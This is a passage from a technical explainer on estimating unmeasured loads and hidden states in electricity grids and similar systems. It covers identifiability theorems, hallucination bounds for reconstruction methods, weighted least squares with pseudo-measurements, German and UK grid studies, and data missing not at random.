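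The measured block B is recoverable, and the record length that Vu and colleagues need grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Their proof assumes that A is symmetric, so any two variables influence each other equally. It also assumes that the system is stable and starts at zero, and that every variable receives independent Gaussian noise of the same strength. Real systems will often break at least one of these assumptions. Relaxing them would not remove the rotation problem, because more general systems allow even more transformations of the hidden part.

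Many newer models don't assume linear laws. A neural ordinary differential equation, for instance, uses a neural network to calculate how fast each variable changes, with no physics built in. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, prove that unlimited, noiseless data identify such a model if and only if the data include every state variable.

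Known structure can help, depending on which variable the instruments record. Loman and colleagues study two quantities that drive each other:

dX₁/dt = f(X₂) − cX₁

dX₂/dt = X₁ − dX₂

The function f and the decay rates c and d are unknown. A record of X₁ alone determines all three if d is not zero and f is locally invertible and not a straight line. A record of X₂ alone determines only the sum c + d and the combination f(X₂) − cdX₂.

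In the simulation by Loman and colleagues, the true rates are c = 0.8 and d = 0.3. Rates of 0.6 and 0.5 have the same sum, and adding 0.06X₂ to f compensates for the change in their product. This second model reproduces X₂ exactly from any starting state, provided the starting value of the hidden variable, X₁, can be adjusted. But at steady state X₁ equals dX₂, so the second model overestimates X₁ by two thirds. When Loman and colleagues fitted the equations to synthetic data from eight starting states, the curves for X₂ passed through the data points, but the curves for X₁ were wrong, and many different versions of f fitted equally well.

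Developers sometimes compare only summary statistics, which lets even more wrong models pass. Jiang, Andreou and Chen (2026), in *Causal Fingerprints Reveal Hidden Mechanisms in Partially-Observed Dynamical Systems*, adjusted simplified models until the observed variable had the correct mean, variance and decorrelation time (how long its past values stay informative). The models still attributed individual events to different hidden causes. Jiang and colleagues expose this difference by comparing each model's estimate of the hidden state before and after the model receives later readings. Because those estimates depend on the model, the comparison can show that two models disagree but not which is right.

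### One set of sensors, any number of readings

An operator might hope to estimate hidden loads by learning their usual pattern. Two readings can't determine how 10 kilowatts is divided among three houses tonight, but a year of quarter-hourly data contains 35,040 such pairs, and a large enough neural network might find the pattern in them.

It can't, if the sensors never move and the operator knows nothing else about the loads. Tachella, Chen and Davies (2022), in *Sensing Theorems for Unsupervised Learning in Linear Inverse Problems*, give a short proof. Let H be the measurement matrix and z the readings. Every reconstruction of the form

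f(z) = H⁺z + v(z)

fits the readings exactly, where H⁺z is the smallest state that matches them and v is any function whose output lies in the null space of H. On the feeder, H⁺z is the equal split. The function v can then move kilowatts among houses 2, 3 and 4 by any rule whatever, and the result still fits all 35,040 pairs. If a network trained on those pairs returns one particular split, the choice came from its design or its starting values.

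Several different sensor sets can remove the obstacle. Suppose each of the four houses always draws the same share of the total load. The operator installs the one house meter at houses 1, 2 and 3 in turn, for a month each. This gives three of the shares, and the fourth follows by subtraction. The operator can then calculate every load from the transformer reading alone.

Tachella and colleagues generalize this. The state has n variables, each of S sensor sets takes m readings, and k is the dimension of the set of states that actually occur. In the moving-meter example k is 1, because a single number, the total, determines everything else. Their conditions are:

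- The combined rows of all S measurement matrices must have rank n. This requires m to be at least n/S.
- For almost every choice of sensor sets, m greater than k + n/S is sufficient.

The moving meter has n = 4, S = 3 and m = 2. The sufficient condition requires three readings per arrangement, but two are enough here. If the loads can vary in all n directions, no finite number of incomplete sensor sets can determine every possible distribution of states.

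The "almost every" result may not apply to a grid operator's meters, because it covers sensors that each record a random mixture of all the variables, and a house meter records only one. For single-variable sensors, Tachella and colleagues cite a result from matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table with missing entries. If the states lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace and the arrangements differ enough, m has to be at least (1 − 1/S)k + n/S. For n = 30 houses whose loads combine k = 3 shared patterns, measured with S = 10 arrangements, this bound is 5.7, so the minimum is six meters. With a single arrangement, the minimum is 30, a meter at every house.

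The theorems don't specify how many readings the operator needs from each arrangement, and they assume that the same patterns hold throughout. If the operator takes two years to move its six meters ten times, and half the households on the street buy heat pumps in the meantime, the early and late readings come from different sets of loads.

A known symmetry can replace the extra sensors. If the set of possible states stays the same under some transformation, one instrument can provide the information of several. For example, if any pattern of loads on the feeder could equally occur with the houses swapped, the meter at house 1 also provides evidence about the other three. Tachella and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for cyclic symmetries, which come from repeating one transformation. For a plume that can appear anywhere around the shore of a round lake, the condition is more than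 2k + 2 measurements. Mirror symmetry helps much less, and its condition is more than 2k + n/2 + 1. With n = 100 points along the shore and k = 5, the first condition gives 13 measurements and the second 62. Both conditions hold for almost every measurement matrix, but not necessarily for all.

Identification fails completely when the sensors share the system's symmetry. The transformer meter reads the total, which stays the same when houses are swapped, so on a street of interchangeable houses that meter alone would provide no information about the null space. The instrument at house 1 helps because swapping the houses changes its reading.

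### How large a false detail can be

A method that must return one complete state has to supply the part that lies in the null space. In medical imaging, where networks reconstruct a scan from fewer measurements, the details they add can look like anatomy. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traced such false details to methods that reconstruct two states well even though their difference lies in or near the null space. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of accelerated brain scans in which image quality was rated good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences.

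Iagaru and colleagues give a precise definition of a hallucination. They start from a set of realistic states and a limit on the measurement noise. A method hallucinates a detail of size η on a true state if three things hold:

1. The true state plus the false detail is itself realistic.
2. For all the noise under consideration, the output lies within η of that false state and at least η away from the true one.
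3. For at least one case of that noise, the method returns the false state exactly.

For the feeder, we define the distance between two states as the difference in voltage drop at house 4. When house 4 draws all 10 kilowatts, the voltage drop there is 10.5 percent, but a method that returns the equal split gives 8 percent. The equal split is realistic and fits the readings, so the error of 2.5 percentage points is a hallucination by this definition.

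The main theorem covers methods whose outputs are realistic and match the readings within the noise. Such a method hallucinates a detail of size at least 2η if and only if two conditions hold. First, it must be too accurate on the false state, reproducing it perfectly for at least one of the relevant noise values and coming within η of it for all of them. Second, the readings from the true and false states must differ by at most twice the noise limit. So a method that is always right on evenings with an equal split must be wrong on the evening when one car takes all the power, because both evenings give the same meter readings. A developer can check the conditions without knowing the true state.

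The size of the possible error depends on the feasible set, which contains every realistic state that could have produced the readings. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. On the feeder, the possible voltage drops at house 4 run from 5.5 to 10.5 percent, so the diameter is 5 points. Two bounds follow:

- No method can have a worst-case error below half the diameter, 2.5 points. The equal split achieves this, because 8 percent is the middle of the range.
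- A method whose output is realistic and matches the readings can never be off by more than the full diameter, 5 points.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove that any method that matches the readings and gives a single, definite answer will hallucinate details of every size below half the diameter on some state in the feasible set. A better network or longer training can't change this limit, because it doesn't depend on how the method works. It can change only with different measurements, less noise or a smaller set of realistic states.

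Their algorithm estimates the diameter by searching a library of known states for those that would give the observed readings, within the noise, and taking the largest distance between them. As the library grows, the estimate approaches the true diameter from below, provided the library samples every part of the realistic set. Half the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error. But the full estimate is not a safe upper bound, because the library may lack the dangerous case. For example, if no recorded evening has all the load at house 4, the calculated range will be too narrow.

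One of their experiments shows how strongly hallucinations depend on the library and the noise. They shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained networks to restore them. No two images in the library had exactly the same small version, so the calculated diameter without noise was zero. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, even though its training set contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. With noise, different digits could share a small version, and hallucinations appeared and were worse at the higher noise level.

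### Which assumption fills the gap

Engineers seldom draw conclusions from readings alone. They also know that power and mass are conserved, and they have seen many other feeders and rivers. This knowledge is often enough to work out what the readings leave undetermined, but it's worth checking which part of it determines the answer and whether that part could have been shown wrong by the data.

A true law can be too weak to determine which model is right. In the river, conservation of mass requires c + d = 1 if no pollutant breaks down or leaves the upper pool by another route. This reduces two free numbers to one, but both the fast-flow and the slow-flow model already satisfy it, so their forecasts after the spill differ as much as before. If the developer also assumes that the upper pool empties at the same rate as the lower one, only the fast-flow model fits. The choice then depends on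 that assumption, which no reading in the record could contradict, because the upper pool held no pollutant while the readings were taken.

Developers also often combine a known physical term with a neural network that learns the rest, but a flexible network can compensate for errors in the known term. Loman and colleagues consider dX/dt = f(X) − dX, where the network supplies f and the decay rate d is unknown. Because f can compensate for any value of d, the data determine only the sum f(X) − dX. They conclude that such a hybrid contributes no mechanistic knowledge beyond a plain neural equation. Even when the model fits well, the fitted d is not a measurement of the decay rate.

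More specific knowledge can make the parts of a model identifiable. In a model of predators and prey, Loman and colleagues require the interaction between the species to be zero whenever either is absent. With records of both species, this constraint makes the growth rates and the interaction identifiable. A biologist can test the constraint, at least in part, by watching the prey where there are no predators.

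For the two quantities that drive each other, if only X₂ is measured, assuming that both decay at the same rate makes everything identifiable. Training then fits X₂ perfectly and returns 0.55 for both rates, half their true sum of 1.1. The true rates are 0.8 and 0.3, so the assumption is false, and it makes the estimate of the settled X₁ 83 percent too high without worsening the fit.

Most assumptions about household loads fall between these cases. If the houses on the feeder also have the same average use, the transformer should record four times as much energy over a year as the meter at house 1. A ratio of six would refute the assumption, but a ratio of four would not confirm it, since house 4 might use far more than average and house 3 correspondingly less.

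Information from outside the readings can also reduce the uncertainty. If each house has a 7-kilowatt fuse, the range of possible voltage drops at house 4 shrinks to 3.5 points, and the smallest achievable worst-case error falls from 2.5 points to 1.75. Whether the fuses are there can't be determined from the two meters' readings, but an electrician can check by opening the boxes.

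## How unmetered loads are estimated, and the errors that result

To decide whether to slow down car charging this evening, an operator needs one voltage for each house, even where the readings allow a range. Operators therefore guess the unmetered loads, state how uncertain each guess is, and use the real readings to correct the guesses as far as possible. The method of guessing can change the final error by more than a factor of ten.

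### Weighted least squares

The usual way to combine guesses with readings is weighted least squares, which finds the state x that minimizes

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Each zᵢ is a reading or a pseudo-measurement, hᵢ(x) is its predicted value in state x, and σᵢ is its typical error, which is much larger for pseudo-measurements. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) puts the maximum error at 2 percent for a smart meter's power reading and up to 50 percent for a pseudo-measured load.

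When h is linear, the minimum has an exact formula,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ². When h is nonlinear, the solver linearizes it around a starting guess, uses the formula to calculate a correction, and repeats this until the state stops changing.

On the four-house feeder, suppose we estimate from past bills that houses 2, 3 and 4 have evening loads of 2, 3 and 4 kilowatts, each with a typical error σ of 40 percent, or 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts. These estimates add up to 9 kilowatts, but according to the two meters, which we treat as exact, the total for these houses is 10. Weighted least squares divides the missing kilowatt in proportion to σ², so house 4 gets 0.55 of it, house 3 gets 0.31 and house 2 gets 0.14. The estimated voltage drop at house 4 is then 8.6 percent.

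The method also gives error bars, because the matrix (HᵀWH)⁻¹ contains the expected squared errors of the estimated loads. In this example, the 95 percent interval for the voltage drop at house 4 runs from 7.8 to 9.4 percent, but it depends on the 40 percent that the operator assumed. The interval appears to put the house safely within its 10 percent limit. If house 4 is charging a car and drawing all 10 kilowatts, though, the true drop is 10.5 percent. The interval doesn't change in that case, because both meter readings stay the same.

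### Where the guesses come from

The simplest estimates come from a standard load profile, the average consumption of one type of customer over the day, with versions for different seasons and days of the week. German operators have long used a household profile called H0, from the energy industry association BDEW. *On the Impact of Smartification Strategies for the State Estimation* (2023) scales this profile by each home's annual consumption. If the profile assigns 0.006 percent of the year's energy to a quarter-hour, a home that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year is estimated to use 0.21 kilowatt-hours in that time, an average of 0.84 kilowatts.

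A profile averages many homes, so it is much more accurate for a hundred homes than for one. The home in the example may be drawing 0.2 kilowatts, or 5 if someone is cooking. Such differences from the profile largely cancel across a big group.

*On the Impact of Smartification Strategies* estimates solar output by scaling the output of one installation in the grid to the size of each of the others, since the weather is nearly the same across a low-voltage grid. The method also needs the voltage at the connection to the medium-voltage grid, which the paper takes from the same simulation that supplies the true values. An operator with no instrument there would have to guess that voltage too.

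If the transformer has a meter, the operator can divide the measured total among the houses in proportion to their annual consumption. Suppose houses 2, 3 and 4 use 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Their shares of the 10 kilowatts are then 2, 3 and 5 kilowatts. The total is now correct, but the split assumes that each house's share this evening is the same as its share over the year.

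A third option is to train a model to predict the loads. *Generating peak-aware pseudo-measurements for low-voltage feeders using metadata of distribution system operators* (2024) does this for whole feeders, using information operators already have on file. Peaks need special attention because a model trained to minimize average squared error tends to predict values near the middle of the range, while overloads happen at the top. Developers can also train the predictor end to end, which means adjusting it until the final state estimate is accurate, even if the individual predicted loads are not. *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* (2026) does this for grids with few instruments.

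### A test on two German networks

Zimmermann, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Scenario-Based Grid Simulations with State Estimation*, compared profile-based load estimates with estimates that start from a measured total. They used two networks from SimBench, a public collection of model German grids. The rural network has 109 connection points, each a single-family home, and the urban one has 53, each a building with six flats.

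They first added households, car chargers, heat pumps and rooftop solar in line with the German government's targets for 2025 to 2045, under which electric cars rise from about 4 to 84 per 100 households and heat pumps from about 4 to 42. For five years in that period, they then calculated the voltage at every node in each year's 35,040 quarter-hours and treated the results as the true values.

They also varied the quality of the equipment. In the poor version of the rural network, the transformer is rated at 160 kilovolt-amperes instead of 400, and the cables are thinner. No limits were broken with good equipment. With poor equipment, the transformer exceeded its rating or a voltage differed from nominal by more than 5 percent in nine of the ten combinations of network and year, starting in 2025. The highest load on any cable was 98.6 percent of its rating.

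The researchers then withheld most of the true values and estimated the voltages from the rest. Smart meters covered about 15 percent of the connection points (16 in the rural network and 8 in the urban one), which the paper gives as the current legal minimum. The weighted least squares program assumed a typical error of 1.7 percent for real readings and 40 percent for pseudo-measurements. It estimated the current in every cable, then calculated the voltages by starting from the substation's voltage and subtracting the drop along each cable in turn.

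The three metering set-ups were:

- smart meters only, with the total load estimated from the H0 profile
- smart meters and a meter for the transformer's total power
- smart meters and a power meter on each line leaving the transformer

With poor equipment, the median errors for the first two were:

| Instruments | Rural network | Urban network |
|---|---|---|
| Smart meters only | 24.8 percent | 6.0 percent |
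| Smart meters and total transformer power | 1.4 percent | 0.5 percent |

An earlier version of the paper has 24.6 and 1.7 percent for the rural network.

To calculate these percentages, Zimmermann and colleagues take the gap between the estimated and true voltage at every node in each quarter-hour, divide it by the highest true voltage in the network at that moment, and average over the nodes. They then average over up to 200 quarter-hours in which a limit was broken, and report the median across the scenarios. On a 230-volt grid, 24.8 percent is about 57 volts.

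That is a very large error for a voltage estimate. Even in the 2045 rural scenario, the true voltages fell to about 0.93 of nominal, while the substation's target was 1.025. An operator who ignored the smart meters and assumed the substation's voltage at every house would have been wrong by roughly 10 percent at the worst house, and by less on average. In the rural network, the estimate from smart meters alone was therefore less accurate than that assumption.

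Zimmermann and colleagues also placed the meters favourably, at the nodes drawing the most power at that moment, which no operator could know in advance. Random placement gave larger errors with smart meters only, but placement made almost no difference once the transformer had a meter.

### An error in the total

Zimmermann and colleagues trace the large errors to the H0 profile, which doesn't reflect car chargers or heat pumps. The program estimated the network's total load from this profile and divided it among the houses, so the estimate for every unmetered house included part of the error. A smart meter corrects the load at its own house, but a transformer meter corrects the total directly.

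This explains why one extra meter helps so much, but not why the error is so large. According to the paper, the profile underestimated the load. If so, the error would be largest if the program missed the load completely. It would then return the substation's voltage everywhere, and the error at each house would be the true voltage drop, at most about 10 percent. An average error of 24.8 percent is only possible if the program overestimated the loads.

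The results for the cables point the same way. With smart meters only, the 99th-percentile error in the current estimates was more than 130 percent of the cable's rating. No cable actually carried more than 98.6 percent of its rating, so errors that large must have been overestimates. The program also raised many false alarms. In the rural network with poor equipment, it reported a cable overload in 64 percent of the cases where there was none.

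Leaving out car chargers and heat pumps can't by itself cause a voltage error larger than the true voltage drop, so something else in the smart-meter-only set-up must have inflated the load. The paper doesn't identify it. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that Angioni and colleagues reported mean errors of 10 to 30 percent for similar estimators with 15 percent metering, so their result is not unusual in the literature, but 24.8 percent is still a poor guide to the error a real operator would see. The comparison still supports metering the transformer, because doing so corrects the total load whether the profile overestimates or underestimates it.

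Solar panels can cause the opposite error. A household profile without generation shows a house drawing power at midday, when the house may be supplying power instead. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their estimator only at times when high demand caused the problem, although solar power was already pushing voltages too high in the poorly equipped rural network in 2025. They leave open how accurate the estimator is when solar power is the cause.

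A transformer meter may help less when houses have solar panels, because generation and consumption can cancel in the total. Suppose house 2 on the four-house feeder draws 5 kilowatts, house 4 supplies 5 kilowatts from its rooftop panels, and the other two use nothing. The transformer meter reads zero. If the operator divides that zero among the houses, the estimated voltage is the same everywhere, but the true voltage at house 4 is 2.5 percent higher than at the transformer.

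Operators also lack data on small generators at a national scale. In its March 2026 report on the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, said that missing production data for generators under 1 megawatt had limited the investigation.

### What remains after the total is right

Once the transformer has a meter, the remaining error comes mainly from how the program divides the total. An operator looking for voltage violations cares about the worst houses, not the average error of 1.4 percent. The grid technology forum of the German engineering association VDE therefore sets a target that 99 percent of voltage errors be no more than 2 percent of nominal.

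In the urban network, the set-up with a transformer meter met that target, with 99th-percentile errors of 0.9 to 1.6 percent. In the rural network with poor equipment, neither the transformer meter nor the meters on the outgoing lines were enough, and the errors were 2.6 to 3.6 percent. With an error of 3.6 percent, the true voltage could be 0.944 of nominal, below the 0.95 limit, when the estimate is 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that such an estimate can reveal severe violations but may miss marginal ones.

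Meters on the outgoing lines helped most where the lines carried uneven loads. In the most heavily loaded quarter-hour of the 2045 rural scenario with poor equipment, the average error was 39.0 percent with smart meters only, 2.3 percent with a transformer meter and 1.3 percent with a meter on each line. But in the rural network with medium equipment, the line meters gave a median error of 2.0 percent, twice that of the single transformer meter. Zimmermann and colleagues say that the loads there were already close to the assumed shares, so the line meters added little. The higher error is still strange, because readings that show how the load is divided should not make a properly weighted estimate worse. The weights or the method of sharing out the load may partly explain it.

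The results with a transformer meter are also somewhat optimistic, because Zimmermann and colleagues divided the total using the same annual consumption figures they had used to create the true loads. A real operator would use old bills, and a household that bought an electric car last month would be assigned far too small a share. The researchers argue that less accurate shares would only strengthen their conclusions. That may be true of the ranking, since the smart-meter-only estimate also depends on the shares, but the error in the urban network could rise above the 2 percent target.

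Better information about the houses could improve the split. *Distribution Grid State Estimation With Limited Actual and Pseudo Measurements* estimates conditions at unmetered nodes on feeders whose only instrument is at the transformer. It uses weather data, time data and the locations of devices such as solar panels and heat pumps.

Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet checked their results on real feeders, which would require extra instruments at nodes that normally have none. Duerholt, Zdrallek and Bauhaus (2025), in *Evaluation of a Grid State Identification through Cable Distribution Cabinet Measurements*, installed such instruments on a real low-voltage grid in Kiel to compare metering strategies. From 2029, German operators will need such estimates to limit the power of car chargers and heat pumps when the grid is overloaded.

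### Would more smart meters have been enough?

According to the abstract of the German study, the errors are large without instruments at the transformer, "regardless of smart meter penetration". But all the reported results are for about 15 percent metering. The claim about higher shares is based on the argument that even at 70 percent metering, the total would still depend on the wrong profile.

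When Zimmermann and colleagues put meters at every node to check their program, the average error was below 0.1 percent in every scenario, so the error must fall somewhere between 15 and 100 percent metering, probably gradually. Suppose 100 houses each draw 4 kilowatts, the profile gives 1 kilowatt for each, and the operator uses meter readings where they exist and the profile elsewhere. Each unmetered house is then underestimated by 3 kilowatts, so the total is 255 kilowatts too low with 15 meters and 90 too low with 70.

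Other studies find that enough smart meters can replace instruments at the transformer. According to Zimmermann and colleagues' summary, Koch and colleagues tested this on six SimBench low-voltage grids and found that it becomes feasible when between 30 and 60 percent of customers have a smart meter. In the VDE forum's own study, the requirement is 70 percent with smart meters alone and 15 percent if each outgoing line has a meter. Zimmermann and colleagues describe Koch's result as consistent with theirs, which is true at 15 percent metering, but Koch's result doesn't support the word "regardless".

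Asman and colleagues disagree with the German study, finding that a single transformer meter is not enough. They also used six SimBench grids, and their voltage errors were between 0.27 and 0.58 percent with a meter on every line leaving the transformer. With only one meter at the transformer, the errors were well above their target in five of the six grids, and they judged the estimates unsuitable for managing overloads.

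Much of this disagreement is about how accurate an estimate has to be. Asman and colleagues wanted voltage errors of no more than 0.5 percent, while Zimmermann and colleagues used the VDE target of 2 percent. The urban results that pass in the German study have errors of 0.9 to 1.6 percent, and would fail the stricter target if both studies measured errors the same way. An operator can accept the looser target if its voltages stay far from their limits, but probably not if it has a long rural feeder close to its voltage limit.

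### Models that go straight from readings to voltages

A neural network can replace the least squares solver altogether. It takes the available readings as input and returns the voltage at every node in one pass, which is much faster than repeating a large calculation until it settles. To train it, developers need examples in which they know the voltage at every node. A partly measured grid can't supply those, so they usually generate them:

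1. Choose a load for every house, often from profiles or recorded data.
2. Calculate all the voltages with a power-flow program.
3. Keep only the values that real instruments would record, and add random noise to them.
4. Train the network to return the full set of voltages from those values.

*Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) follows this pattern with SimBench networks. A graph neural network mirrors the layout of the grid, and each node repeatedly updates its values using those of its neighbours. The true voltages come from power-flow simulations. The simulated instruments have normally distributed errors centred on zero, and the more precise type has an error rate of 0.2 percent for voltage and 0.5 percent for active power. The study varies the observable share of the grid in steps of 10 percentage points and includes switch positions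 that change how the network is connected.

These tests are useful, especially the ones that vary switch positions, because a model can easily learn one layout and fail on another. But errors centred on zero are the easiest kind to handle, and a meter registered at the wrong house or a reading that arrives an hour late causes a different kind.

Other recent versions are meant to work with fewer instruments or on more than one grid. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) is designed for grids that have too few phasor measurement units to determine the state. These units record voltage and current with precise timing. *IP-GNO* (2026) builds physical laws into a graph model intended to be inductive, meaning that it would also work on grids that were not in its training data.

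Physical laws rule out impossible voltages, but on the four-house feeder, the equal split and the evening when house 4 draws everything both obey them. The network chooses between these two states on the basis of its training examples. If it minimizes the average squared error, the best answer it can learn for a set of readings z is

x̂(z) = the average of all training states that give the readings z

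Suppose the meters show 12 and 2 kilowatts. In 95 percent of the training examples with these readings, the three unmetered houses share the load equally, and in the other 5 percent house 4 draws all of it. The network learns to return the average voltage drop at house 4, which is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 8.125 percent. If the developers retrain it with examples in which house 4 draws the whole load half the time, it returns 9.25 percent. That is still below the 10 percent limit, even though the drop exceeds the limit in half of those examples. A model that returned probabilities instead of one voltage could show how often the limit is exceeded, but those probabilities would also come from the loads that the developers chose.

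In a simulated test, unlike in a field test, the developers can check every node, including those without a meter. But if the test and training examples come from the same simulator, they share its assumptions about who owns a car and when they charge it, so a low error means that the network has learned the simulator well.

Real recordings can make the simulated loads more realistic. Zimmermann and colleagues describe FeederBW, a dataset from Treutlein and colleagues with two years of measurements from 200 German low-voltage feeders. It includes power flows for every minute, the number of homes on each feeder, and the capacity of the solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps connected to it. The data are good for learning a feeder's total load, but the total doesn't show how much each home uses.

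*Machine-learnt state estimation for optimization in low voltage distribution grids* identifies the lack of suitable training data as an obstacle to using learned estimators in practice. Its method needs no measurements for training and relies only on the grid's layout. The paper tests the method on two test grids and one real-world example. Such a model is easy to set up on a street with no past readings, but the cable layout doesn't show whether someone has added a car charger at the end of the line.

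### Predicting the load of whole substations

UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the south-east and east of England, has used machine learning on a much larger scale. In 2022, only 10 percent of its about 117,000 substations had equipment that reported the load remotely. For the rest, somebody had to visit and take a reading. In its £2 million *Envision* project, which ran from December 2020 to September 2022, the company built models to estimate the load at all of its low-voltage substations.

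The models provide yearly, monthly and half-hourly values, which planners use to decide where to reinforce the grid or pay customers to shift their demand. UK Power Networks' *Envision and Foresight* lists reducing the need for physical sensors as one of the aims. In its account of the results, UK Power Networks says the predictions ensure "100% visibility of the LV [low-voltage] network", although for most substations this means a predicted load rather than a measured one.

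The project summary reports "83% overall confidence" for ground-mounted transformers and 61 percent for pole-mounted ones, without defining the figure. It's easy to misread this as an 83 percent chance that a prediction is right. An earlier progress report, UK Power Networks' *Network Innovation Allowance Progress and results from 2021/22* (2022), explains how the company measured accuracy at that stage. It used 1 − MAPE, where MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error:

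MAPE = average of |predicted load − measured load| / measured load

At the time, the model for ground-mounted transformers scored about 75 percent. The final figures very probably use the same measure. If so, the predictions were off by an average of 17 percent of the measured load for ground-mounted transformers and 39 percent for pole-mounted ones. Pole-mounted transformers usually serve only a few customers, so one household with unusual habits can change the total a lot, which may explain much of the difference.

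An average error of 17 percent is good enough for ranking thousands of substations by how busy they are, but less suitable for deciding whether one of them is overloaded. If a transformer rated at 500 kilovolt-amperes has a true peak of 520, a prediction 17 percent too low gives 432, and the transformer appears to have comfortable spare capacity.

Calculating a MAPE requires measured loads, so the figures describe only substations where somebody had taken measurements. For the first trials, UK Power Networks chose areas with a history of monitoring data so that it could validate the predictions. The company doesn't say in its summaries which substations the final 83 and 61 percent come from. They may include some that staff had visited, but most of the 117,000 had no remote monitoring to check the predictions against.

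The company's list of lessons gives some reason to expect larger errors at unmonitored substations. Accuracy differed between areas and transformer sizes, partly because some had more real-time monitoring data than others. Records that assigned customers to the wrong transformer also had a large effect on accuracy. By mid-2022, the project had found 120 data problems and corrected more than half of them at the source. A wrong customer list can show up at a monitored substation as a gap between the predicted and measured load, but an unmonitored substation has no measured load to compare with the prediction.

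## Missing not at random: when the gaps depend on what is missing

An operator can generalize from measured substations to unmeasured ones only if the two groups are alike or it can allow for the differences. Whether it can do so depends on why some substations have instruments and others don't. An operator that chose substations at random would probably get a fair picture of all of them, but one that monitored only the substations it was worried about would overestimate how busy the grid is.

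Statisticians sort the reasons a value can be missing into three kinds, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let Y be the value of interest, such as a house's load this evening. Let X be everything on record whether or not Y was measured, such as the house's annual consumption. The indicator R is 1 if an instrument recorded Y and 0 otherwise.

| Kind of gap | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
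| Missing completely at random | P(R = 1 given X and Y) is the same for all X and Y | A technician draws lots to decide which houses get a meter |
| Missing at random | P(R = 1 given X and Y) depends only on X | A river gauge records every day in winter and on randomly chosen days in summer, and X includes the season |
| Missing not at random | P(R = 1 given X and Y) depends on Y, even where X is the same | A flood washes away the gauge that would have recorded its peak |

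The term "missing at random" is misleading because such gaps can follow a strict pattern, as long as the pattern depends only on recorded data. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Missing at Random or Not*, describe data missing completely at random, where gaps occur purely by chance, as a simple case but rare in practice.

Whether values are missing not at random can depend on which other variables are recorded. Suppose a flood gauge fails only when the water at a bridge upstream passes a certain height. The gaps depend on the missing levels if the data leave out the bridge's readings, but once those readings are included, the gaps depend only on recorded values.

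### The term that no reading describes

Suppose an operator has 1,000 feeders and meters 200 of them, and 2 percent of the metered ones, or four feeders, break a voltage limit. It wants the share for the whole grid. If Y is the largest voltage drop on a feeder and d is the limit, that share is a weighted sum:

P(Y > d) = P(Y > d given R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y > d given R = 0) × P(R = 0)

With the operator's numbers, this is 0.02 × 0.2 + q × 0.8, where q is the share of unmetered feeders that break the limit. The records supply the other numbers but contain no information about q, because a feeder with R = 0 has no reading. Another ten years of data from the same 200 feeders would not help. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that a larger random sample doesn't help either, since it adds missing values along with the new readings.

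To get a single answer, the operator has to assume something about q, usually that it equals the metered rate, perhaps after allowing for X. How reasonable this assumption is depends on how the gaps arose.

### Where instruments stand and when they fail

Preferential sampling means choosing sites in a way that depends on the quantity the instruments measure. If an operator puts voltage meters on streets where customers have complained about flickering lights, the metered streets will have more voltage violations than the rest. If it prefers streets with new equipment because installation is easier there, the metered streets will probably have fewer.

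Knowing only that an air monitoring network is preferentially sited isn't enough to tell whether its average pollution reading is too high or too low. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that China's national stations tend to be closer to larger and dirtier factories. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) cite research suggesting that US states' choices of site leave high pollution underrepresented in the data.

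An instrument can also fail because of the event it should record. A storm that brings down a power line also cuts off the meters along it and perhaps the radio mast that carries their readings. The surviving readings then come mostly from calm weather.

Other failures have little to do with the missing values. US agencies test each ozone monitor every two weeks with gas of a known concentration. If the monitor reads more than 7 percent too high, the agency discards everything since the last successful test. That removes a long stretch of data, but it includes both clean and dirty days. Very high pollution also shouldn't exceed the range the monitors can measure. Monitors for fine particles (PM2.5) must measure up to at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and Mu and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of daily readings were below 100.

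### Germany's metering rule

Section 29 of Germany's metering act, in gesetze.legal's *Ausstattung von Messstellen mit intelligenten Messsystemen und modernen Messeinrichtungen*, lists three groups that operators must equip with smart meters first:

- customers who use more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year
- customers with an agreement that lets the operator limit devices such as heat pumps and car chargers
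- owners of generators, mostly solar panels, rated above 7 kilowatts

For everyone else, a smart meter is optional. The thresholds come from a cost-benefit analysis. In the Bundestag bill, the expected saving is 10 euros for a customer who uses less than 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year and at least 80 euros for one who uses more than 6,000. It is sensible to install meters first where they are expected to save the most, but this makes the metered customers a poor sample of all customers.

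The operator can correct for the rule, though, because it knows each customer's annual consumption. Suppose a district has 200 heavy users, who each draw 3 kilowatts on a winter evening, and 800 light users, who each draw 1 kilowatt. The true average is 1.4 kilowatts. The operator has meters at 100 heavy and 40 light users, so the plain average of its readings is 2.4 kilowatts.

Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each reading by one over the chance that a customer of that type has a meter. Half the heavy users have a meter, so each of their readings counts twice. One in 20 light users has one, so each of their readings counts 20 times. The weighted total is 2 × 100 × 3 + 20 × 40 × 1 = 1,400 kilowatts, and dividing by 1,000 customers gives 1.4 again.

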